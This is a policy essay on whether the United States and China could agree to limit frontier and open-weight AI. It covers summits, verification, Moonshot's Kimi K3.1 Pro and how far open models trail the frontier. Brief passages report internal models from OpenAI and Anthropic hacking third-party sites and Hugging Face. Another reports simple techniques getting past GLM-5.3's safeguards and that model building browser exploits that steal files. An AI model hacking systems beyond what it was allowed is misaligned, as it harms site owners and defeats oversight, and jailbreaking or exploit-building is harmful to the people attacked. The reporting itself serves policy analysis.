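# Whether the United States and China can agree to control frontier AI, including open-weight models

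## What a US-China agreement on frontier AI would have to do

The United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Both governments see AI as a source of economic and military strength, and both have grown nervous about what the strongest models might do if people misuse them or no one controls them. They have discussed this on and off since 2024. Most recently, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Just before the meeting, the United States had tightened limits on sales of advanced AI chips to China.

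To control frontier AI, the United States and China would need a rule that stops a company in Hangzhou or San Francisco from releasing a dangerous model, which is much more than two presidents mentioning guardrails at a summit. Whether the two governments could establish such a rule is an open question, and people who try to answer it tend to rely on three claims.

One argument is that a binding agreement cannot work unless China joins it, because China has its own AI developers and could keep building AI alone. *The AI arms race is putting safety last*, published in Pearls and Irritations, argues that if China can eventually copy or steal every major American breakthrough, a permanent race cannot make America safe, and lasting safety will take some international cooperation.

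Another claim is that American policy assumes talks with Beijing are pointless. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Washington's lead official for the AI talks, gave good evidence for this on 8 September 2026 when he said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Adam Conner, Damian Murphy and Jonathan Fritz quote the remark in the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) and suggest that Chinese cooperation might change Bessent's answer, or that nothing would. Two months later, Bessent told a New York audience that the two countries planned a channel for rapid warnings about serious AI incidents, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Nine days after that, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global AI regulation, according to EconoTimes'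 *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The planned channel makes the claim look too strong. A narrower claim, that the American government finds talks useful but shared limits useless, is harder to dismiss, because such a government would behave much as this one has.

The last claim is that zero-sum thinking makes a deal harder to reach. In a zero-sum contest, one side's gain is the other's loss, so no deal can leave both better off. Bessent said in April, "If we don't win in AI, then it's game over," a line The Economist repeated in *MAD problem* (2026), a survey of the prospects for AI diplomacy. A milder version of this view is concern about relative gains, meaning how much one side gets from a deal compared with the other side, rather than with having no deal. A government with that concern may reject an agreement that makes both countries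 safer because it also makes the rival a little stronger.

The American developer Anthropic supports efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety, and its *2028 AI leadership* argues that a large American lead would help them. Tong Zhao, a specialist in nuclear negotiations at the Carnegie Endowment, told The Economist that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior counterpart, and that the "unequal treaties" of the 19th century have left officials wary of any deal that might lock China into second place. If Zhao is right, the lead that makes Americans comfortable about negotiating also makes Chinese officials more reluctant to do so.

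### Frontier models, and why a release is final

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Lawmakers who need a fixed threshold often use training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model, because a developer can estimate it before anyone knows what the finished model can do.

A trained model is a file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training has adjusted until the model performs well. The developer of a closed model keeps that file on servers it controls, and customers send requests over the internet. The developer can refuse or log a request, ban a customer or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file, and anyone can download, run and modify it. People often call such models open-source, though strictly that term implies more than the weights.

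Nobody can recall a published model, because anyone who has copied the file can run it on their own hardware with no link to the developer. Deleting the original stops new downloads from that source, but the existing copies remain and can be shared again. A safety fix reaches only the users who choose to install it, and a user with some skill can retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

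A rule about open weights therefore has to take effect before release or, failing that, very soon after. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* proposes a rule that would apply soon after release. The United States would require cloud providers and download sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face to check that foreign open models had passed American safety certification before hosting them. This would slow the spread of an uncertified model, but it would not reach private copies or hosts that neither government controls. In *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (2025), Wharton professor Kevin Werbach asks, as a question for research, whether open models could include "kill switches" or digital fingerprints. It would be unwise to plan a treaty that relies on them.

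Leading American developers mostly keep their best models closed, while leading Chinese developers mostly publish theirs. A limit on releasing weights would therefore affect China more, and a limit on the largest training runs would affect the United States more. But the American government, like Beijing, supports open models. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) notes that the US AI Action Plan endorses them as a pillar of innovation.

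### The dangers that both sides might want to limit

Proposals for talks return again and again to four dangers:

- Cyberattack: a model that is good at finding software flaws could help a small group disable banks, power grids or factories.
- Biological weapons: a model with expert knowledge could help individuals make a pathogen that they could not have made unaided.
- Loss of control: a model could pursue ends its developers did not intend, in ways they fail to notice or cannot stop.
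- Military escalation: AI in weapons or command systems could turn a misunderstanding between two nuclear powers into a war.

Loss of control sounds less speculative than it once did. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that internal models had hacked third-party sites, as the Center for American Progress recounts. Trade is as much a reason as goodwill to treat cyberattacks as a shared danger. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* relays the argument that an attack that shut down large parts of Chinese manufacturing would have global effects similar to those of the COVID pandemic.

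Even when a use of AI endangers both countries, one or both may refuse to give it up. Werbach points out that many dangerous uses, such as finding unknown software flaws to attack, also have military or intelligence value, and doubts that either country would renounce them. There is therefore more room for agreement on threats from third parties or from the model itself. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment argues for narrow talks on extreme risks, including forms of misuse that neither government can contain alone.

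### Who would be bound

AI companies would have to comply with any agreement the two governments signed. The main American developers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their Chinese counterparts, which trail them by some months, include Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. The American companies have far more funding. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan compared Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent in 2025 alone.

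Few other countries could upset a deal between the United States and China, at least for now. *MAD problem* puts their joint share of the world's frontier computing power at 90%. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses a broader count and estimates that 72% of AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, or 82% together. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang similarly puts American capacity at roughly seven times China's.

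Ownership is even more lopsided. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the total and five American companies owned over 70%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad, so it understates what they can use.

Judging by these numbers, a two-country agreement could cover most of the computing power that frontier training needs. Computing power seems a weak argument for China's importance, since a tenth of the world's supply doesn't give it much of a veto. China's importance is better explained by how much its companies do with that tenth and by their publishing the resulting models, which people can run almost anywhere.

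Both governments can already stop a company from releasing a model, though the United States began doing so only recently. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" for frontier models, which the administration has kept secret and which the Center for American Progress describes as de facto licensing. The administration also took Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks by applying export controls, which forbid sending technology abroad or require a licence for it. OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. Chinese open-weight models are exempt from the framework, so the United States currently restricts American companies more tightly than Chinese ones. In China, according to Werbach, the Cyberspace Administration supervises licensing assessments for chatbots, and the law requires companies to register their algorithms.

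### Five levels of agreement

"Agreement" can mean anything from a meeting to a treaty with inspectors. We can separate these into five levels, ordered roughly by how much each government gives up.

| Level | What each government takes on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange of information | It tells the other what it knows about risks and ways to test for them | The AI dialogue that the two governments announced in September 2026 |
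| Incident notification | It warns the other when something serious goes wrong | The incident channel that they agreed on at the same time |
| Parallel declarations | It states the same principle as the other, with no means of enforcement | The 2024 statement that humans, not AI, should decide to use nuclear weapons |
| Reciprocal limits | It restrains its own developers on condition that the other does too | Hypothetical: neither country lets a developer publish a model that fails an agreed bioweapons test |
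| Verified treaty | It accepts binding limits and lets others check that it keeps them | Hypothetical: an international body inspects data centres for forbidden training runs |

The two governments have reached the first three levels but not the last two. The American text on the dialogue, reproduced in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), gives the purpose as "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for all AI. The Chinese text uses "AI" instead. On the incident channel, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported shortly before the September summit that officials had discussed a notification system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Joe Biden and Xi made the nuclear statement in Lima in November 2024,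 and China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* describes it as brief and non-binding.

Some specialists would go no further than the top few rows of the table. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes a modest exchange of technical best practices. This would involve no negotiation and would exclude export controls and open-source policy. The Center for American Progress wants the talks to go further, towards "pacing the frontier", which means moderating the speed of development so that methods of control can keep up.

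Even the modest options need care. Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University told The Economist that data for monitoring AI safety are hard to distinguish from data that help to develop AI. *MAD problem* describes one way around this, in which the two countries agree on how to test models but each keeps its own results private. This falls somewhere between an exchange of information and a reciprocal limit. Its weakness is that neither side would learn whether the other's models had passed.

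### Four tests of feasibility

An agreement is feasible if both governments want it, each can check the other's compliance, each can make its own developers comply, and the arrangement can survive a change of leaders or a crisis. A verified treaty has to meet all four conditions, but an exchange of information requires little more than the first, so a successful exchange is weak evidence that a treaty is feasible.

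The United States and China may both want talks without wanting the same agreement. Singer recounts that at the first official talks, in Geneva in 2024, the American side brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese side brought foreign-policy officials who hoped to get export controls lifted. Ryan Fedasiuk, a former Biden administration official, still thinks China's stated concern about AI safety is a performance meant "to make the Americans look bad". The Center for American Progress counters that China's leaders have a self-interested reason to be concerned. An uncontrolled AI that caused nationwide chaos would threaten the Communist Party's rule, and the party probably expects such an AI to come from a hurried American company sooner than from a Chinese one. This argument is guesswork about what party leaders think, but it has the merit of not depending on their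 goodwill.

Verification, or checking that the other side is keeping the agreement, is easy for some limits and very hard for others. If a Chinese company publishes a model in breach of a deal, American officials can download it and test it. The Wire China cites this as a reason to cooperate on open-weight models. Officials cannot do the same with a model that a company trains in private and never releases. Checking for such models would probably require inspections, or reports on data-centre activity to an independent body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Critics of cooperation doubt that anyone could monitor or enforce such a deal.

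Each government would also have to secure compliance at home, and it could fail to do so even after signing in good faith. China Focus notes that administrations of both American parties used tariffs and export controls to try to pull American companies out of China, but that most of the companies rerouted their business instead. Domestic lobbying can also weaken a rule before it is adopted. The Trump administration reportedly considered action against Chinese open-weight models, met significant resistance from American technology companies, and has not acted. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* suggests that overlapping agency mandates may be a more immediate constraint on the AI talks than strategic mistrust.

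An agreement would also have to last, and US-China cooperation has a poor record of lasting. China broke off climate talks in 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, had visited Taiwan. American policy can change just as quickly. The Biden administration's Diffusion Rule, which governed exports of AI chips, did not outlast the change of president. At the September summit, the two sides agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, Associated Press, 2026), which could help keep a future incident from ending all other cooperation. But the present calm may not last. A day after the Shenzhen meeting, analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed what could strain it: the new American curbs on AI chips, an unfinished tariff deal and shifting politics in Washington.

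## Kimi K3.1 Pro and the argument that China must be included

The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026. For the first twelve days, customers could use the model only through Moonshot's own apps and programming interface. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and since then anyone with enough hardware has been able to run a copy. No American agency had authority over either step. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that by early December Kimi K3.1 Pro was the most capable open-weight model in the world. The model is therefore a good test of the claim that no AI agreement can work without China.

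Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with far more post-training, in which a developer has a finished model practise tasks and reinforces whatever works. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of AI agents that write and run code, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, compared with 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Moonshot also tested how well the model could exploit flaws in real software, and deliberately reduced this ability by removing material about cyberattacks from the training of the version it meant to publish. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that this version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without any cuts and 33.3% for K3. Moonshot said it made the cuts because it did not want to push the limits of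 what freely available models can do. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, called the disclosure unusual for a product launch.

Removing the material doubled the model's failure rate on the tasks, from 9.5% to 19%, but undid only about a sixth of the gain since K3. A likely explanation is that writing an exploit is mostly programming, which Moonshot was trying to make the model better at. If so, a treaty that only required developers to filter their training data would leave much of the hacking ability in place.

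### The argument step by step

The case for including China goes like this:

1. A company outside American jurisdiction builds a model capable enough to do serious harm.
2. The company publishes the weights, and copies spread to every country, including the United States.
3. A limit that binds only American companies therefore leaves the danger in place, while those companies bear the cost.

It follows that a limit on dangerous open models has to reach Chinese developers, and the government with power over them is in Beijing.

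Moonshot clearly built and published a capable model. It is harder to show that such a model is dangerous, and the best evidence comes from another Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without human help. Anthropic gave it only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 also had strong abilities of this kind. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models.

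Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but researchers at Epoch AI also found that GLM-5.3 could do real damage. They gave it security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users, and had it use them to work out attacks. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that it compromised six recent versions of the browser for about $1,000 each. The web pages it built could read files on a visitor's computer and send them to an attacker. The researchers ran the tests offline and could not repeat the result with Chrome.

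So Anthropic's restraint gave defenders about five months, which helped but did not stop the ability from spreading. Criminals and spies are already interested. In August, researchers at the firm Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

Defenders use open models too. When OpenAI's models breached the download site Hugging Face, it used an earlier Z.ai model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* contrasts this with the view of Papadatos, a safety researcher, that attackers move faster because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Papadatos seems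 right about hospitals, but the argument may not apply to large software companies.

Binding China alone would not be enough either. On 1 December Amazon published the weights of Ergo, now the best American open model. Raschka puts it about three months behind K3.1 Pro. Without Chinese open models, the best freely available model would be about six months behind the closed frontier instead of three. The Chinese government could fairly ask what the US government planned to do about Amazon's open models.

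The argument is also stronger for misuse of open models than for loss of control. A criminal can use any model that is good enough, even if it is not the best in the world. But if loss of control is most likely to begin with the most capable model anywhere, a rule that applies only to American companies would cover the riskiest systems for as long as those companies lead, and how long that lasts depends on the size of their lead.

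### How far behind the Chinese models are

To measure the lag, Raschka used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. For each open model, he counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as high to when the open model's weights became public. K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had matched or beaten 64 days before 4 November. By 3 December the gap was 93 days. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, 368.

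The best open models have lagged by an average of four months on Epoch AI's own general index since January 2026. The difference in score is similar to that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete and puts the lag at 4.4 months.

The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* combines cyber tests into an index and finds that GLM-5.3 matches the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute ran two kinds of test on the older GLM-5.2, described in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* One is a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or taking a program apart to see how it works. The other is a simulated network that the model must break into by itself. One such network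 requires 32 steps in sequence, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Measured by | Open model | Skill | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 2 months at release, 3 months on 3 December |
| Epoch AI | Best open models since January 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | Leading open models | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
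| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | 6–7 months |

Some of the disagreement comes from the date on which the count ends. Raschka's figure for K3.1 Pro grew from 64 days to 93 because 29 days passed, and it will keep growing until someone publishes a better open model. Using 23 October, when Moonshot began selling access, would have given 52 days. That shorter figure is a better guide to what Chinese developers can build, while the longer ones are a better guide to what the public can download.

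The studies also tested different models. Barry's estimate came out in October, shortly before K3.1 Pro, so it doesn't show how that model would perform. K3.1 Pro's general score is a poor substitute because Moonshot specifically held back the model's hacking skill. Moonshot reported that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash solved 85.7% of the exploit tasks, more than K3.1 Pro.

Hacking ability has also advanced at a different pace from other AI abilities. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. Jumps that large lengthen the time open models take to catch up. The lag is probably also longer on long tasks, because a model that can carry out each step of an attack may still fail to complete a sequence of 32. AISI treats results from its simulated networks as weaker evidence than results from its short tasks because it has fewer of the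 networks.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against judging models from every year by one set of tests, because each benchmark belongs to a particular era. Raschka counts only models that the public can use, but American companies may have reached the same scores months earlier with models they hadn't released. If so, the true lead is larger by an amount that outsiders can't measure.

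The gap between open models and the frontier seems to be closing in cybersecurity, where AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025 and four to seven months for the models it tested in 2026. The general figures show no such trend. Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days behind in 2025 and Kimi K3 95 days behind in July 2026. Open models have stayed a few months behind the frontier for over two years, even as the frontier has advanced a great deal.

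For a negotiator worried about cyberattacks, the most useful of these numbers is six to seven months. That is roughly how long only the United States would have a dangerous new ability if American companies kept it closed and nobody else held back.

### Whether China has an AI ecosystem of its own

The inclusion argument also assumes that China has an AI ecosystem of its own. This is truer of some parts than of others.

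Developers are the strongest part of China's AI industry. Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba all build models close to the frontier, and the best Chinese open model is ahead of the best American one. But they rely partly on distillation from American models, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026) lists three sources on which Chinese companies have relied: the outputs of American models, smuggled Nvidia chips, and Nvidia chips rented in data centres just outside China. It is unclear how well Chinese developers would do without American models to distil. They would surely still have capable engineers, and they already have each other's published weights.

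Chips are the weakest part. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 6 million. Huawei's best chip has about a seventh of the power of Nvidia's B300, and half that of a chip Nvidia began shipping in 2022. These figures imply that Huawei will produce roughly a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia this year. Somala and Bye expect it to stay about four years behind until 2030. China cannot buy the machines that make the densest chips, and its own versions probably won't arrive until after 2030.

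Satellite images show the same shortage. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) counted cooling units in images of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia and estimated that its buildings could hold the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. That makes the campus one of the largest AI sites in China, but it has only about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. Electricity is not the constraint, and in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, Yew and Wen (2026) write that China's vast expansion of its power supply could help it narrow the gap.

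Chinese companies make up some of the shortfall by renting computing capacity abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts the foreign cloud capacity available to China this year at the equivalent of a million H100s, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. This year's figure is about twelve times the capacity of the Horinger campus. A Chinese model may therefore depend heavily on American chips abroad. It may also depend on American chips that are in China despite a ban. In July, the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips.

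Many users of Chinese models are outside China. *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026) reported in June that GLM-5.2 was among the ten most used of the more than 400 models available through OpenRouter. Microsoft was also considering Chinese models for its platforms. Price is part of the attraction. AISI found that, at the developers' advertised prices, tasks that both models solved every time cost $15.17 each with Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2. The companies that run open models for others have grown accordingly. One, Fireworks, was processing over 40 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day by August, twice the volume that OpenAI's programming interface had handled in late March, according to Cloutier and colleagues.

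Downloads measure use less reliably than traffic of this kind, because one copy of a model may sit unused on a hobbyist's disk while another serves thousands of a cloud company's customers. A high Chinese share of world downloads would show that the models are widely distributed, but not how many people depend on them.

Much of this distribution runs through American companies. Moonshot put K3's weights on Hugging Face, as The Decoder reported, and Fireworks is in California. The US government therefore has some control over how easily businesses can find and use Chinese models, but not over copies people have already made.

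The phrase "its own ecosystem" therefore overstates China's independence. China can produce near-frontier models, but it uses a lot of American hardware and some American model outputs to do so. If the United States cut off both, China would slow down. Supporters and opponents of negotiation disagree mainly about whether it would slow down enough.

### Keeping China far enough behind

Anthropic describes a version of 2028 in which democracies hold a commanding lead. To achieve this, it recommends that governments tighten controls on advanced chips, disrupt distillation and speed up AI adoption at home. The US government has begun to do the first two. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind as a result. On this view, an agreement with China is unnecessary because Chinese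 models will be too weak to matter.

A model that can write a working attack on a hospital's software is dangerous however far it trails the frontier. Mythos Preview showed in April 2026 that it could build exploits, and an open model had a similar ability about five months later. With a nine-month lag, this would have happened in January 2027. The four extra months would have been valuable for patching software, and may be worth the considerable effort of getting them. They would be worth less against biological weapons, where defenders cannot simply send out a patch.

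A large American lead in chips may not put China far behind in AI. In an older forecast, the AI Futures Project explained that China could be only three to six months behind, even if America had five times the computing power, because companies in both countries divide the chips among themselves. Google, which probably had the most computing power of any American company, had about 15% of the world's advanced capacity, while OpenAI had 5–10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. The lag depends on how much computing power goes into a single project, so China could catch up without making more chips if Beijing pushed its companies to pool the ones they have.

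A better version of this objection grants that China will keep building models but asks whether that matters for everything an agreement might cover. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's roughly ninefold advantage over China in computing power matters more than a few months' lead in research. As AI systems take over more of the research, computing power turns into research speed, so the United States could slow down for safety and still recover its lead. Parrack takes seriously the possibility that China pools its chips or that export controls fail. But if he is broadly right, the American government can limit its own largest training runs without waiting for Beijing. This would do nothing about Chinese open weights, but it does mean that the claim "nothing works without China" is too sweeping.

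### Leaving China to regulate itself

Perhaps China would restrain its developers without any agreement. The Chinese government does not want its own banks hacked, it already licenses chatbots, and Moonshot's decision to weaken K3.1 Pro suggests that Chinese companies worry about misuse too. In August Z.ai gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, in controlled environments. If this continues, an agreement would only put in writing what was going to happen anyway.

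The evidence so far suggests that the restraint is real but limited. Z.ai did not keep GLM-5.3 closed for long, and Epoch AI's researchers described it as widely available by November. Axios reported that Chinese developers were training their open models to be better at cyber tasks while some American companies slowed their releases. Moonshot took a commercial risk by cutting a skill that its rival DeepSeek kept more of, and it may well decide not to do so again.

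The government's incentives are mixed as well. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) presented K3 as an achievement for the city. Open models win foreign users and prestige for China, while much of the harm from misuse would fall on people elsewhere. A government that considers only its own interests will therefore regulate less than other countries would like. Countries often face this kind of problem, and they usually deal with it through agreements in which each side restrains its own companies in return for the other's restraint.

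Still, the objection is partly good news for negotiators, because the more China would do for its own reasons, the less they have to ask of it.

### The Paris Call and the case for a wider forum

Others accept that China must be included but doubt that two rivals should settle the matter alone. Every country would suffer from a harmful release, and any country with enough chips could eventually produce one. A wider forum might also be easier for Beijing to join than a deal Washington drafted.

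The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November 2026, shows what such a forum can produce without the United States or China. Six countries signed it, including France and Canada, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

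Moonshot had published K3.1 Pro's weights five days earlier. Nothing in the Call would have prevented this, and even if the Call had prohibited it, the six governments could not have made Moonshot comply. It would be unfair to blame the text's weakness entirely on the two absences, since diplomats often write vague declarations even when every important country attends. But the six governments would have had the same difficulty enforcing a stronger text, because most frontier developers and most of the chips are under US or Chinese jurisdiction.

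The Call got some American companies to promise things that their own government had not. If OpenAI and Anthropic get used to sharing incident alerts with foreign governments, American officials could find it easier to ask the same of everyone. There is no obvious way to do the same in China, because a Chinese company is unlikely to accept foreign oversight that Beijing has not approved.

A deal between the United States and China would not cover other countries. Those countries have little frontier computing power today, but a company could escape the rule by moving its training or hosting to one of them. The two governments would then need those countries to adopt the rule as well. The United States and China would be in a strong position to ask, since together they control most of the chips and models that other countries want.

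## The American and Chinese AI plans of July 2025

The United States and China published national AI plans days apart in July 2025. The American plan is subtitled "Winning the Race". The Chinese plan calls for "global solidarity" and describes AI as a public good for all humanity. Read alone, the two plans overstate China's readiness for an agreement on frontier AI and slightly understate that of the United States. The two governments were writing for different readers, and each has since done things that nobody could have predicted from its plan.

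### What each plan asks for

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) is mostly a list of tasks for American agencies. It covers innovation, infrastructure and international diplomacy, and its recommendations usually name the department that should carry them out. Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, who signed the introduction, compare the competition over AI to the space race. They predict that whichever country has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards.

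The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) came out on 26 July at the World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai. Its 13 points call on "all parties" to act, but none gives a Chinese ministry a task or a deadline, so China would not break a promise by failing to act on them.

| | American plan | Chinese plan |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Global dominance in AI | AI that benefits all countries, especially poorer ones |
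| Who should act | Named federal agencies | "All parties" |
| The other country | A rival whose influence and access to chips the United States should limit | No mention |
| International rules | Work with like-minded countries and resist burdensome rules | Use the United Nations as the main channel |
| Open models | Encourage them and let the developer decide what to release | Encourage them and write safety guidelines for open-source communities |
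| Dangerous models | Have federal agencies test frontier models with their developers | Build a system for testing risks and share information about threats |

The American plan's chapter on diplomacy does not mention negotiating with Beijing. It recommends that the State and Commerce departments use American influence in international bodies to promote innovation and "counter authoritarian influence". The chapter's complaint is that bodies such as the UN and the G20 have too often favoured heavy regulation or vague codes of conduct, or have let Chinese companies shape standards for facial recognition. It also recommends tighter controls on chip exports and pressure on allies to match them.

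China's plan does not mention the United States, though its call to "reduce and remove technology barriers" is presumably about American export controls.

Both plans still contain something a negotiator could use. The Chinese plan asks countries to share information about AI safety threats and to develop emergency responses, which resembles the incident channel that the two governments agreed on 14 months later. The American plan also deals with incidents, but only within the United States. The Chinese plan also suggests "mutual recognition" of safety assessments, in which one country accepts the results of another's tests, though mainly as a way to help developing countries.

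Of the two plans, only the American one mentions biological weapons. It would require federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders and customers, and the government would try to persuade allies and partners to do the same. Buyers could avoid screening by ordering from Chinese suppliers if the rule did not cover them, so screening would be a sensible subject for talks, though the American plan does not suggest this.

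### Why both plans favour open models

The White House argues that open models have "geostrategic value" because businesses and researchers around the world might adopt them as a standard, so it wants the leading ones to be American. China's plan promotes international open-source communities and the sharing of technical documents so that poorer countries can build on existing work.

Neither plan has a rule for models that are too dangerous to publish. The American plan comes closest with its tests for national security risks, but it leaves the decision to release a model to the developer. The Chinese plan calls for the open flow of "non-sensitive" technology resources, so Beijing could hold back a model it considers sensitive without contradicting the plan.

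Both governments hope to win foreign users with free models, which a limit on open weights would make harder. Each therefore has a reason to accept a limit only if the other does. If Washington alone stopped its companies from publishing their best models, foreign users would turn to Chinese ones, and if Beijing alone did so, they would turn to American ones. A reciprocal limit would remove that worry, at least until a third country had a comparable model to offer.

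### What Chinese leaders say at home

The Chinese plan is written for foreigners, so it would be fairer to compare the American plan with what China's leaders tell their own officials. Xi gave a speech on AI in 2025 to the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership. CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), a translation from a Georgetown University research centre, shows that he stressed the importance of achieving superiority in AI and the need for better Chinese chips and software. He also spoke about risks and asked for new laws. China's domestic strategy, called AI+, appeared shortly after the American plan and describes AI as "a new focus of international competition", as Werbach notes.

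Both governments want to be ahead, but Werbach thinks they imagine the contest differently. The Trump administration thinks someone can win it. Chinese leaders seem to see it much as the Biden administration did, as a race that a country can lead but perhaps never finish.

This may matter more for an agreement than how friendly either text is. A government that expects to win soon has a reason to put off any limits until it has won, whereas one that expects to compete indefinitely has more reason to make the competition safer. If Werbach is right about the Trump administration, American officials who stopped believing the competition could be won might become more interested in limits, even if they trusted China no more.

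### American officials and global rules

American officials have repeatedly rejected global governance of AI since the plan came out. Kratsios, the director of the White House's science office, told a UN debate in September 2025 that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control", according to Axios (2025). He also called the idea of existential risk from AI an "ideological fixation", according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. In New Delhi in February 2026, he said that the governance of AI "must be local" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026).

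Trump repeated this position before the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, rejecting any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026), a report from China's state news agency, also quotes him promising not to "stifle growth" of something bigger than the industrial revolution. He said that the United States would lead safely and watch AI closely through the Department of Justice. In November he again told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation, and in the same week he agreed with Xi on "minimum guardrails".

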